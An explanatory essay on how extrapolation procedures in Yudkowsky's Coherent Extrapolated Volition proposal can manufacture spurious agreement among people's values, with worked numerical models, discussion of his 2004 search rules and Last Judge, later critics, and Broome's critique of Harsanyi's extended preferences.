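# Spurious agreement among extrapolated human values

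## How an extrapolation procedure can create agreement

A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want after specified improvements, such as more knowledge, longer thought or better self-control. Many philosophers hold that what is really good for a person is what this improved self would choose. In AI theory, extrapolated volition is a candidate answer to the practical question of what a very powerful AI should do for people whose present wishes are mistaken or in conflict. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that such an AI act on the extrapolated wishes of humanity as a whole, and only where those wishes agree.

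Nobody can observe an extrapolated volition, so some model or procedure, here called the extrapolator, has to infer it from facts about the person and assumptions about what counts as an improvement. When an extrapolator returns the same answer for many people, the agreement may reflect their values, or it may be an effect of the extrapolator. Agreement that the extrapolator creates is spurious coherence. Under a proposal like Yudkowsky's, it would allow an AI to act on permission that the people never gave.

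### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky introduces volition with the example of Fred, who faces two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands him box A has followed his decision without helping him. Fred's volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

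The case is so easy that the extrapolation goes unnoticed. The helper has imagined a second Fred, identical to the first except for one belief, and worked out what he would choose. In Yudkowsky's harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the helper wants to know what Fred would want the code of a safe AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education, new skills and answers to moral questions he cannot yet frame. He would probably write a different program depending on how those years went.

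Yudkowsky also warns that calling a process "volition-extrapolating" does not guarantee that it extrapolates anyone's volition. His joking example is a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. He applies it only to Fred, but if it were applied to a whole town, the results would agree closely even if the residents' values differed, because the same wind would move every plant.

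Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies extrapolation to everyone at once. It is what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky describes the state of a person's extrapolation with three quantities, which he calls ad hoc.

Spread is the range of outcomes the extrapolation could reach. Someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on unpredictable events. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want the banana if they got it but would complain indignantly if they didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. At short distance, they would readily agree once someone explained it; at medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument; at long distance, they would find the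 result incomprehensible.

Coherence is strong agreement on a point among many people's extrapolated volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong disagreement. It is not a majority vote, so a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Yudkowsky wants coherence to be easier to counter than to create. When spread and muddle are too high, the AI leaves the problem pending, calls a programmer or shuts itself down.

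These precautions respond to the spread that the extrapolator itself calculates, so an extrapolator that wrongly returned one firm answer for everybody would trigger none of them.

### Where agreement can come from

Some agreement exists before any extrapolation. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia article that restates the proposal, says that nearly all humans might want not to be turned into paperclips (making paperclips is the stock example of a worthless goal an AI might pursue), but might still disagree about pizza toppings however much they reflected. A CEV-guided AI would prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the choice of toppings alone.

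Extrapolation can also create agreement by correcting mistakes. Two people who both want the diamond but disagree about which box to open will agree once they know which box it is in. Yudkowsky expects much human conflict to be like this. Disagreements can rest on different guesses about simple facts, on poor solutions to problems that more thought would solve, or on impulses that would matter less if we were the people we wish we were. Extrapolation is meant to produce agreement by correcting such things, and that agreement is not spurious merely because it was absent at the start.

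How much agreement to expect from extrapolation is disputed. Stuart Armstrong, in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, points out that a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, yet would build very different worlds if they had complete power. Becoming more like the person one wishes to be increases the influence of those ideals, so he argues that coherence becomes harder the further one extrapolates. If he is right, near-unanimity after a long extrapolation should surprise us. One reply under his post was that a proper extrapolation would have people judge specific situations as they are lived, which would leave little room for grand ideals. The disagreement depends on whether human conflicts are mostly about facts or mostly about ends, and neither side offers measurements.

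The remaining source of agreement is the extrapolator itself, which can create it in several ways. In the simplest, an extrapolator that knows little about a person fills the gaps with a default, and it may well use the same default for everyone. Researchers can look for this in language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, by having a model answer a questionnaire as each of many described people and comparing the results with real answers. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) did so for personality and moral reasoning, with 1,144 such descriptions, or personas, per model. On personality, nearly every simulated population was more clustered than the human one, with a few groups near the human centre and none at the extremes. Adding personas does not fix this, because the clustering comes from the model, not the sample size. These models were only predicting the answers people give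 today, whereas an extrapolator has to go well beyond those answers, with less evidence to correct it.

An extrapolator can also lose individual detail. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) splits each person's answer to a survey question into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. In a dataset where the same people answered twice, 61.2% of the variance in these deviations was stable between the two occasions. Most of the stable part concerned particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more and cilantro less than most people do, and the language model recovered about a tenth of it. Guessing the average for everybody was more accurate than the models in all four of the paper's datasets. A model can therefore get a respectable accuracy score while capturing almost nothing about how people differ.

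Longer descriptions may not fix this. Ahn and colleagues got a small gain from them, but *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya and Singla, 2026) reports that simulated people became more alike as their descriptions grew richer, and that the simulations lost disagreement between human subgroups.

An extrapolation procedure can lose individual detail without narrowing the overall range of answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that the persona accounted for about 19% of the variance in real people's answers, but 70% and 73% of the variance in two language models' answers. Yet on several questions about authority and social trust, the simulated answers varied at least as much as the human ones. An extrapolator with this fault could keep the differences between types of people and drop the differences within a type. The extrapolated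 farmers in a district would then all agree with one another, and their disagreement with the teachers might look sharper than it is.

Assumptions about the improved person can remove a disagreement by definition. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred gives a public-spirited reason, but he actually hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky concludes from these facts about Fred that the extrapolated Fred would be horrified by the plan. Stipulating that improved people feel no hatred would lead to the same conclusion about Fred, but also about a man who has thought about his hatred for years and stands by it. This man's extrapolated values would then agree with those of Steve's friends, though nothing about him supports that agreement.

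Stipulations of this sort are hard to avoid. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith asks why the improved self should have vivid imagination or empathy, why it should judge when calm rather than impassioned, and why what people want to want should outrank what they want. Facts alone do not answer these questions, so whoever specifies the improvement brings in their own value judgments. A commenter under Armstrong's post parodied the temptation to assume that opponents hold their views only because of a deprived childhood, some missing mathematics or a neurosis, and that after extrapolation "they'll of course get over those things".

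Finally, whoever chooses the procedure may choose it because it yields agreement. Arbital advises that if volitions fail to cohere everywhere, the designers probably picked a silly way to construe them and should think again. That is reasonable, but it is one-sided, because the designers reconsider only when a procedure fails. Suppose that each candidate procedure independently has a one in ten chance of producing spurious coherence. After twelve tries, the chance that at least one has done so is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. The article similarly warns that an attempt that passed after a dozen tries would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Yudkowsky permits this kind of search only under restrictions.

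### A model with a shared default

The pull towards a default is the easiest of these routes to put into numbers. Let a person's position on some proposal be a number, negative for opposition and positive for support, with larger numbers for stronger feeling. Write v_i for the correct extrapolated position of person i, and m for a default that is the same for everyone. The extrapolator returns

e_i = (1 − w)v_i + wm

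where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the default. At w = 0 each person gets the correct result. At w = 1 the extrapolator ignores the people and returns m every time. Yudkowsky's own list of fallbacks, in case CEV does not work, includes something close to that extreme, namely to extrapolate from "an idealized generic human".

Take four people at −6, −2, 2 and 6, a default of 5 and a weight of 0.8.

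| Person | Correct position | Person's share (0.2 × position) | Default's share (0.8 × 5) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −6 | −1.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Ben | −2 | −0.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Cleo | 2 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Dev | 6 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

In their correct positions, two people oppose the proposal and two support it, with equal strength on each side. The extrapolator reports four supporters and no opponent. The range of positions shrinks from 12 to 2.4, and the average moves from 0 to 4. Even Ana, the strongest opponent, is reported as mildly in favour. An AI that took these outputs at face value would conclude that the group's values show coherence, when the correct positions cancel out.

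A weight lower than 0.8 can also produce agreement. Ana's output turns positive once w passes 6/11, or about 0.55. At w = 0.5 she is still slightly opposed, at −0.5, and the vote is three to one. Milder dissent disappears at lower weights. If the strongest opponent had started at −1, any weight above one sixth would have produced agreement.

The outputs keep the four people in the right order and lie on a straight line against the correct positions, so the correlation is exactly 1, as it would be for any w below 1. Someone who checked the extrapolator only by correlation would find no error. Ahn and colleagues note the same limit in their own measure, which gives high scores to predictions that rise and fall with people's deviations even if the values do not match. Comparing values would reveal the error, since the outputs here miss by 4.4 on average, but that requires knowing the correct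 positions. Survey researchers can compare predictions with people's real answers, but nobody has a record of what Ana would want after a thousand years of thought.

A person's reflection may not lead to a single number. *On the limits of idealized values* raises the possibility that where a person ends up depends on the order in which they read certain books or have certain experiences, even if they eventually go through all of them. In Yudkowsky's terms, that person has wide spread. The formula shrinks spread along with everything else. If a person's reflection could end anywhere from −6 to 6, the formula puts them between 2.8 and 5.2. They come out in favour whichever way their reflection goes, so they look settled enough to count towards coherence.

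Inaccuracy alone is unlikely to produce such agreement. Suppose the extrapolator puts each person on the wrong side one time in five, and its errors are independent from person to person. The four people above would come out unanimous only if it got both people on one side wrong and both on the other side right. The chance of that, counting both directions, is 2 × 0.2² × 0.8², or about 5%. With a hundred people split evenly, the chance is practically nil. Independent errors also hide real agreement. If all hundred people favoured the proposal, the extrapolator would report that about eighty did. Under CEV's rules, errors like these mostly lead to inaction.

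Adding more people does not cancel errors that are shared. In the table the extrapolator misses Ana by 8.8, Ben by 5.6, Cleo by 2.4 and Dev by −0.8. The sizes vary, but every error moves the person towards 5. Yudkowsky hopes that the volition of a whole planet might be easier to predict than that of one individual, and imagines an approximate extrapolation that gives 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition. Large numbers can justify such confidence if the errors are independent, but if the errors are shared, the interval will be just as narrow and can be in the wrong place. Yudkowsky did worry that a ban on simulations detailed enough to be conscious might introduce "systematic biases", a form of shared error, into the extrapolation, and he left the problem open.

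### Two warning signs

If the agreement comes from the people, it should depend on who they are. The first warning sign is therefore that the same extrapolator produces the same consensus for a group with different values. In the model, the closer w is to 1, the less changing the group can affect the result.

This is only grounds for suspicion. Almost any group of humans would refuse to be turned into paperclips, so a consensus on that point would survive every swap and still be real. It helps to bring in people who are known to disagree about the question at issue. Even then, we usually know only that they disagree now, and their disagreement might be of the diamond-in-the-box kind, which a good extrapolator would rightly resolve.

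The other warning sign is that the same people would agree on something different under an equally defensible extrapolation procedure. The two versions might differ, for example, in the order in which the imagined selves learn things, when nobody has strong reason to prefer one order over the other. If everyone supports the proposal under one version and opposes it under the other, the unanimity depends a good deal on the choice of version.

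This inference can also fail. In his essay, Carlsmith considers a related rule of thumb, that a process of persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content, and observes that this is also true of some ordinary ways of coming to value things. People grow attached to their home town and their family, and would have grown attached to others had they been born elsewhere, but few would call those attachments fake. Real reflection might likewise lead the same people to different shared conclusions by different routes. Yudkowsky allows that different starting procedures may settle into different self-consistent endpoints, and he would accept any of them that turned out to be a good place to live. The phrase "equally defensible" is also open to dispute, because an advocate of either version can always say that the other is worse. Answering that requires a judgment about what counts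 as improving a person, which is where the extrapolator's assumptions first came in.

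## Yudkowsky's 2004 rules for finding a procedure that coheres

The 2004 paper ends with Yudkowsky's answers to questions people had asked him. In reply to Question 9, about how the procedure forces individual volitions to cohere, he writes that it "doesn't force anything". The aim is to find out what humanity wants, and humanity, in this sense, may want nothing coherent. Programmers who avoided that result by computing something else would have solved a subproblem but lost sight of the project's purpose. Yet in the same answer he allows them to try several procedures and keep one whose output coheres.

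### The search and its five conditions

Yudkowsky expects some agreement without any search. Gandhi and Martin Luther King both love everyone, he writes, so their wishes add up, whereas the wishes of two groups that hate each other cancel out. If agreement of this kind is not enough, he thinks it acceptable, though dangerous, to try more than one plausible definition of "want". He does not count this as gerrymandering as long as five conditions hold:

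- The search looks only for coherence and imposes no other constraint.
- It covers a small set of procedures.
- It accepts a procedure that is good enough and does not look for the best one.
- The procedure itself does not force coherence where none exists.
- A Last Judge, someone appointed to inspect the result, checks that the answer makes sense.

Yudkowsky's example of an acceptable search has one quantitative setting, how far to extrapolate, and two orders of evaluation. The procedure first tries to extrapolate far enough that people's medium-distance wishes agree with one another and more distant future selves don't veto them. If that fails, it takes up its questions in a different order, for instance by settling which of Fred's desires should count before determining what Fred wants. If that fails too, the search ends with the conclusion that humankind doesn't want anything.

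The ban on other constraints stops programmers from searching for a future they happen to like. It does not prevent spurious coherence, because the search selects for coherence. A procedure whose output doesn't depend on the people passes as easily as one that finds values they share.

Accepting the first adequate procedure helps more, because it avoids selecting for heavy defaults. In the earlier model, a search for the most coherent procedure would pick the one with the heaviest default, which depends least on the people. The first adequate procedure may still have a heavy default, though.

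The condition against forcing coherence describes spurious agreement exactly, but Yudkowsky gives no way to test whether a procedure meets it. An outsider can count the procedures tried and confirm that the search stopped at the first success. But to confirm that the procedure found existing coherence rather than creating it, the outsider would already have to know people's extrapolated volitions.

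### Counting the tries

If people's values conflict and each procedure independently has a 5% chance of reporting agreement anyway, the chance of at least one spurious agreement among n procedures is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 14.3% for three procedures and 56.0% for sixteen. The 5% is invented, like the one in ten used in the same calculation earlier for twelve tries.

Yudkowsky also uses the numbers three and sixteen, but for retries by programmers who have obtained a result and found it unacceptable. He would allow them "at least three tries", which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since a free choice among three options carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. He says they should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen. The bits measure how far the programmers can steer the outcome towards something they like. Spurious coherence can occur without steering, so programmers with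 no preference about the outcome would still face the 14.3% chance of it.

The two kinds of retry can also multiply. If the programmers search over two orders of evaluation in each of three attempts, they may make six tries, and the chance of at least one spurious agreement rises to 26.5%.

Once a procedure indicates agreement, the programmers need to know how likely that agreement is to be real. To estimate this, assume also that people's values are initially as likely to agree as to conflict, and that each procedure detects real agreement half the time. If the third procedure tried is the first to indicate agreement, the chance of that sequence is 0.5³, or 0.125, when the values agree, and 0.95² × 0.05, or about 0.045, when they conflict. The probability that the agreement is real is then 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.045), or about 73%.

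| Try on which agreement first appears | Chance of a spurious agreement by then, if values conflict | Chance that the agreement is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 91% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 73% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 43% |
| 16 | 56.0% | under 0.1% |

The last column falls steeply because each failure is evidence that there was no real agreement to find. If the procedures detected real agreement only 10% of the time, each failure would be weaker evidence, and the column would fall from 67% on the first try to 47% on the sixteenth. Either way, a success on the sixteenth try is weaker evidence than a success on the first, and someone who hears only about the success can't adjust for the earlier failures. The arithmetic supports Yudkowsky's advice that after one failure the programmers should rethink their whole strategy before trying again.

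The candidate procedures are unlikely to be independent, because in Yudkowsky's example they would presumably share a model of human minds and differ only in distance and order. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the shared model has a flaw that makes every procedure produce spurious agreement, and that separate failures raise each procedure's total chance of doing so to 5%. Trying three procedures then gives a 7.0% chance of at least one spurious agreement, and trying sixteen gives 18.8%. Searching is less dangerous than it would be with independent procedures, but a second procedure is also a poorer check on the first. The chance that three procedures all produce spurious agreement is about 4%, compared with 1 in 8,000 if they were independent.

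The limit on the number of procedures is also less strict than it looks, because distance is a continuous setting. Following the rule "extrapolate far enough that wishes cohere" means trying one distance after another until the wishes agree. Nearby distances will give similar answers, so they do not count as separate tries. But if the answers change enough across the full range of distances to amount to ten roughly independent tries, two orders of evaluation make twenty, and the chance of a spurious agreement is 64.2%, higher than for the sixteen procedures Yudkowsky warns against.

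If the extrapolator relies more on its default the further it goes, the search can find spurious agreement without any luck. Suppose that, for the four people and the default of 5 in the earlier table, the extrapolator keeps 80% of each person's distance from the default with each decade of imagined reflection. After three decades Ana, whose correct position is −6, comes out at about −0.6. After four she is at about 0.5, everyone is in favour, and the search stops. More distant selves would not veto the result, because they are even closer to 5. The search is safe only if the extrapolator's error estimates are accurate, in which case it would have reported a widening spread and the agreement would not have counted.

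In a thought experiment, Yudkowsky imagines people choosing an extrapolation distance because they expect everyone to agree at that distance. Al-Qaeda programmers, cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, consider what to advise an atheist who is writing an AI. They cannot tell him to count only Muslims, so they tell him to extrapolate everyone to medium distance, even against muddled short-distance opposition. By then, they think, everyone will have accepted Islam. Yudkowsky presents this as evidence that bitter opponents could agree on a procedure. It also shows how easily a distance can seem natural to someone who already expects a particular result from it.

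### Lost detail, generic humans and restricted simulations

The 2004 procedure can also produce agreement without any search. In Question 1, Yudkowsky starts from a detailed model of each mind, then suggests that most fine details might predictably only add to spread, or might not cohere enough with the rest of humanity to be worth extrapolating.

Whether a procedure can safely drop such details depends on what it puts in their place. Suppose everyone shares a mild leaning of 2 towards some proposal, and individual details spread people around 2 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. About 69% of people then fall above zero and support the proposal, while 31% oppose it. A procedure that keeps only the leaning puts everyone at 2 and reports unanimity. If it drops the details but keeps the uncertainty they cause, it still finds 69% support.

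In Question 10 Yudkowsky favours the better treatment because he wants the extrapolation to produce a range of possibilities for the population as a whole. He thinks very coarse modelling "from a tiny information base" might still predict some things correctly. He would enjoy knowing his own choices had played a role in the result, but guesses that CEV can work without this. It may be harmless if one person among billions plays no role, but it becomes a problem if whole groups could change their values without changing the output.

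Another weakness of dropping details because they don't cohere is that people can oppose the same thing for unrelated reasons. A hundred villagers might each object to a dam because of a different field, path or grave, so their objection coheres even though their reasons don't.

The extrapolator can also remove opposition before it looks for agreement. CEV is supposed to respect people's wishes about which of their desires should count, and one source of coherence Yudkowsky lists is the removal of decisions they would not want counted. If the extrapolator wrongly concludes that the villagers would disown their attachment to the land as mere habit, it deletes their objections. The deletion would be legitimate only if they disowned that attachment themselves.

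One of Yudkowsky's fallbacks, if the programmers reject the result of extrapolating actual people, is to extrapolate an "idealized generic human". With only one imaginary person, nobody can disagree, so coherence between people no longer means anything. Two variants give the generic human an initial push towards altruism or "transpersonal philosophy". Another uses an imaginary civilization of genetically diverse individuals "in the 99% niceness bracket". Its members could disagree about many things, but the programmers would have excluded less nice people in advance.

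Yudkowsky offers these as substitutes for a failed CEV, and thinks even continuing "despite cries of gerrymandering" might be better than letting humanity perish. In the same discussion, he says that anyone who tampers with CEV to make it come out "right" may as well abandon it. An AI built on a generic human might do a great deal of good, but no one could accurately say it was acting on what humanity had agreed to want.

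Yudkowsky considers a ban on sentient simulations because a very detailed model of a person might itself be a person. He writes that besides biasing the results, the ban could prevent the extrapolation from starting at all. It could also block the extrapolation of people's decisions on particular moral questions, and he gives the example of what counts as a sentient simulation. The programmers would need to answer that question before they could run the procedure meant to answer it.

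He does not say which way the biases would run. If the programmers exclude whatever they think causes suffering, for example, the simulated people may consider terrible losses with a calm that the real people would never reach. They would then agree to sacrifices that many of the originals would refuse. Each simulation could be accurate in other respects, and comparing them with one another would reveal nothing wrong, since all of them lack the same thing. He asked readers to raise the problem with him again in a year.

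A shared imaginary upbringing can have a similar effect. CEV extrapolates people who have "grown up farther together", partly to include the social forces that make people nicer. If the modelled society puts too much pressure on its members to conform, they will agree where real people would have kept arguing. Yudkowsky allows that CEV may leave out some social influences as not worth extrapolating, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. The choice of influences could determine whether the extrapolated people agree.

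### Different starting procedures

Yudkowsky does not expect the programmers to get everything right. The procedure they write, which he calls the initial dynamic, has to work well enough to determine what procedure people would want in its place. The replacement could then correct the programmers' mistakes.

It could do so only if the initial dynamic's output includes people's objections to those mistakes. Suppose a shared default makes all the extrapolated people favour both a policy and extrapolation procedures that lead to it. They will unanimously choose a successor with the same fault.

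Yudkowsky accepts that the choice of starting procedure could permanently affect the result. "Different classes of satisfactory initial definitions may fall into different self-consistent attractors", he writes, or they may all converge to essentially the same place. An attractor is a procedure that people would choose to keep once they had it, so revision stops there. CEV might survey the possible starting procedures and end points to see whether one stands out as best. If several remain, he would accept any that leads to a good place to live.

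This is a reasonable attitude if the goal is a good future and several good futures are possible. It means giving up the idea that agreement under one procedure shows what people would agree on under every satisfactory procedure. Two groups of programmers could start from the same humanity, use different procedures, and obtain unanimous support for incompatible futures. Each group could also find that its extrapolated people endorsed its procedure, so these endorsements would not help anyone choose between the procedures.

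### What the safeguards can catch

The AI in Yudkowsky's design stops when spread and muddle grow too high, but it can also fail visibly in a second way. If human moral judgment depends on something the AI cannot model, the AI will find that it cannot predict people's judgments, and the attempt will fail early and do no harm. This check is valuable because predictions of present judgments can be compared with a record of those judgments. But a procedure could pass it by predicting today's judgments well, and still rely on a default for the judgments people would make after fifty years of growing up.

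Another precaution is to leave options open where humanity's course is not yet predictable. Yudkowsky later explained that "coherent" does not mean that extrapolated volitions must cohere. The AI should act only on the parts that do cohere, and where there are several attractors, it should keep acceptable paths open without choosing between them. This protects people from an AI that guesses, but like the rule about spread, it relies on the extrapolator's own estimates.

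The 2004 rules also require more agreement for steering humanity towards a specific future than for ruling out a narrow danger. Yudkowsky wants the procedure to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" This caution helps against a weak or partial spurious consensus. It fails in the four-person example because the extrapolator has turned Ana's "no" into a "yes" before the procedure checks for objections. A spurious consensus that something must be prevented also needs less agreement to take effect.

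Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete before he published it. Two days after writing it, he noticed that he had confused designing a starting procedure with designing a pleasant world to live in. He now assigned the rules about coherence and influence to the second task. They might still appear in the initial dynamic, but only if they did not require "unrealistic unanimity" before people could adopt better rules. He also wanted a sufficiently strong win to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely, because strict thresholds could trap humanity in the programmers' first attempt. That danger is real, but his change might leave the most important decision, what to replace the procedure with, less protected against spurious agreement than the original rules suggest.

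Yudkowsky also imagines a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the extrapolated outcome and answers only "go" or "stop". He is not sure that the theory of safe AI will require such a person, and he thinks the role is hard to set up safely.

A judge who sees only the recommended future can't tell whether an agreement came from people's values or from the extrapolator. One extrapolator might work correctly on a population in which everyone's position is 4, while another assigns 4 to everyone, whatever their values are. Both recommend the same future, so the judge has to give the same answer in both cases.

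The judge can still catch procedures whose recommendations are senseless or monstrous. If nearly all spurious agreements led to such recommendations, approval would be good evidence that the procedure worked. But a default based on the programmers' own idea of a decent person would tend to produce a future that looks decent, so the judge would have no reason to stop it.

A shocking result is not a reliable sign of error either. Yudkowsky considers it guaranteed that something in a good future would horrify us, just as America in 2000 would have horrified many people in 1800, including most abolitionists. In one of his examples, the judge sees weeping parents who have lost their infants to an extreme form of individual freedom, reads the "sage justifications in moral philosophy", and must decide whether to shut down the AI because of this. He says that if he wrote down ten such questions,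 he would not get them all right. The justifications would not show where the agreement came from, since the same extrapolation would have produced them.

The one-bit limit applies only to what the judge sends back. Programmers could show the judge the failed attempts, or what the procedure returns for other populations, although the 2004 paper does not require this. The judge would then have evidence about the procedure as well as its result.

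### The later article and its critics

The later Arbital article, whose LessWrong copy Yudkowsky and other editors last updated in August 2023, reverses the emphasis of Question 9. If extrapolation fails to cohere anywhere, the editors advise rethinking the procedure rather than drawing the 2004 conclusion that humanity may want nothing coherent. They find it implausible that there could be no way to help a large group of people, since one could at least give starving people pizza with a topping they like. They allow that every reasonable version of extrapolation might fail, in which case the designers would need some other notion of helping.

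The pizza example is a good reason to expect agreement on a few basic matters, but not on contested ones, where repeated redesign is most likely to produce spurious agreement. Arbital's editors warn against making a dozen attempts but do not repeat the five conditions. They also advise against CEV as the goal of a first advanced AI, partly because even terms like "know more" are complicated and value-laden. They suggest that an AI might have to learn what its makers mean by such terms. An error in what it learned would then affect every person it extrapolated.

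The article keeps a single human who can stop the process, and adds a check in case most of humanity turns out to be selfish. The AI extrapolates the people who contributed to the project and lets them approve or reject the result for everyone. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people that would act unilaterally and with no concern for others if they had unchecked power. If the contributors also reject the new result, the attempt ends.

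Extrapolated contributors may understand far more than a present-day judge, but they are a poor check on the extrapolator that produced them. With the default of 5 and weight of 0.8 from the first example, a contributor whose correct position is −10 comes out in favour, at 2. Removing the unilateral parts can also raise agreement by excluding dissent. Arbital's editors defend the exclusion as fair, arguing that people who would override everyone else have no good complaint when others override them. Even if that is right, the remaining agreement is not that of humanity as a whole.

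General web searches, which were not exhaustive, found no critic who objects directly that Question 9's search could select for spurious coherence, though one may well exist. A commenter on *Coherent extrapolated dreaming*, an essay on CEV, comes close to one part of the problem, complaining that Yudkowsky leaves the word "coherent" vague and that some later discussions drop it entirely. If nobody fixes in advance how much agreement counts as coherence, designers can adjust that threshold, along with other settings, until a procedure passes.

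The closest objection is in Thomas Cederborg's *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (2023). Unlike the judge of 2004, his judge with the off switch is an extrapolated person, and his main fear is an AI that does something far worse than causing extinction. He argues that the procedure that creates the judge and the procedure that sets the AI's goal may share an unexamined, mistaken assumption. The judge might then approve the goal because of the mistake it was supposed to catch.

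Cederborg adds that requiring an extrapolated person to approve of their own extrapolation can make this worse. He imagines Dave, who approves of an extrapolation procedure only if its result is Dave. The requirement favours minds like his over minds that understand what is wrong with the procedure. CEV has a similar requirement, since Yudkowsky wants people extrapolated as they wish to be extrapolated. Cederborg concludes that designers should not rely on a judge for safety, though he does not conclude that they should do without one. He also denies that there is an objectively correct distance to extrapolate. If he is right, a search is not wrong simply because it happens to stop where everyone agrees.

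## Harsanyi's extended preferences and agreement by redescription

A procedure can also produce agreement by redescribing the options people choose between. John Harsanyi made an argument of this kind in welfare economics long before CEV. He claimed that people who want different things still share one set of deeper preferences, because whatever makes them differ can be included in the description of the options they rank.

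Harsanyi wanted shared preferences to compare how well off different people are. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), he imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. Many economists thought such questions had no answer because they were ordinalists, who hold that we can learn about a person's well-being only from preferences. Two friends' preferences may show that each would rather go to the concert than stay at home, but they don't show who would gain more.

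Extended preferences were meant to fill this gap. An ordinary preference ranks conditions of life, such as a person's income, home and schooling. An extended preference ranks pairs, each combining conditions of life with the personal characteristics of whoever lives in them. Greaves and Lederman (2016) point out in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* that "John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus" is ordinary English. If everyone ranked all such pairs in the same order, that order could serve as a common scale of well-being, but if people's orders differed, nobody could say whose to use.

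### The causal argument

The philosopher John Broome examines Harsanyi's reasoning in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (1993). He finds a rudimentary version in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) and the most detailed one in a book of 1977. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. People's preferences have causes, such as their genes, education and experience.
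2. Anyone subject to exactly the same causes would have the same preferences. A single formula with the causes as inputs therefore covers everybody.
3. We can describe the options as fully as we like, so we can write all these causes into them.
4. Once every cause is inside the options, nothing is left outside to make two people rank them differently.
5. Everyone therefore has the same extended preferences.

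In his own notation, Harsanyi writes the utility that person i gets from resources A_i as

U_i(A_i) = V(A_i, R_i)

where R_i lists the psychological characteristics that explain why i's tastes differ from other people's, and V stands for the laws of psychology. Since R_i accounts for all the differences by assumption, V is the same for everyone. Harsanyi admits that we know very little about V and will often misjudge people from other cultures. He doubts he could ever tell whether the admirers of some very esoteric abstract art really enjoy it or only deceive themselves. But he thinks a comparison can be mistaken without being meaningless.

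### The monk and the athlete

Paul grew up in a quiet, devout home and has a calm temperament. Ivan grew up among competitive brothers and is restless. Paul would choose a monk's life over an athlete's, and Ivan would choose the athlete's.

If the options also specify temperament, the monk's life comes with Paul's calm and the athlete's life with Ivan's restlessness. Ivan no longer has to imagine himself fidgeting through morning prayers. If boredom was his only objection to the monastery, that objection is gone, and that part of the disagreement was never about values. Fuller descriptions can legitimately remove disagreements of this kind.

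Next, we can add upbringing and everything else that shaped the two men's tastes. One option is then a monk's life with the devout home that makes a person want it, and the other is an athlete's life with the competitive brothers who make a person want that. Harsanyi's argument implies that Paul and Ivan must rank these two options the same way, but it doesn't determine which one they both prefer.

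An example with invented numbers shows where the agreement comes from. The monk's life gets 8 points for contemplation and 2 for exertion, and the athlete's life gets 2 for contemplation and 8 for exertion. Paul weights contemplation at 0.8 and exertion at 0.2, while Ivan weights them at 0.3 and 0.7. Each man values a life by multiplying its points by his weights and adding the results.

| Weights used | Monk's life, with Paul's upbringing | Athlete's life, with Ivan's upbringing |
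|---|---|---|
| Paul's | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Ivan's | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Those that each life's own upbringing produces | 6.8 | 6.2 |

In the first two rows, Paul and Ivan still disagree about the fully described lives. Both may value being suited to one's life, but each option includes a person who suits it, so this adds the same amount to both columns and changes neither ranking.

The last row treats upbringing only as a feature of the options, so everyone who does the calculation gets the same ranking, with the monk's life ahead by 0.6. But that ranking comes from comparing Paul's score for one life with Ivan's score for the other, and neither man has made that comparison. Ivan knows that the monk would be content, and he still wants the athlete's life.

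### The step that fails

The mistake is in step 4. Including Ivan's upbringing in the description of an option doesn't stop his actual upbringing from shaping how he ranks the options. Broome writes extended utility as U(x, χ; φ), where the semicolon separates the conditions x and characteristics χ that a person contemplates from φ, the causes that actually formed that person's preferences. The variables in φ may all appear in x and χ as well, but with different values. When Ivan considers the monk's life, he contemplates Paul's upbringing, but his own upbringing forms his preference.

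The formula U is the same for everyone, as stated in step 2, but it represents many rankings, one for each value of φ. Harsanyi's conclusion requires a single ranking. The last row of the table produces one by setting φ to the upbringing each option contains, so φ changes from one column to the next.

Broome has a simpler example of the same confusion. Suppose people care more about comfort and less about excitement as they age. A formula for their preferences could then give higher values at greater ages to anyone with more comfort than excitement. This would not mean that they like getting older, since age only determines how they weigh comfort and excitement. A different formula could represent the same preferences with values that fall with age.

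We can test the monk and the athlete similarly. If we divide all of Paul's scores by 0.8 and all of Ivan's by 0.3, each man's ranking stays the same, because all his scores change in the same proportion. But the last row becomes 8.5 for the monk's life and about 20.7 for the athlete's, so the athlete's life now ranks higher. Since that ranking reversed without either man changing his mind, it can't be a preference that they share.

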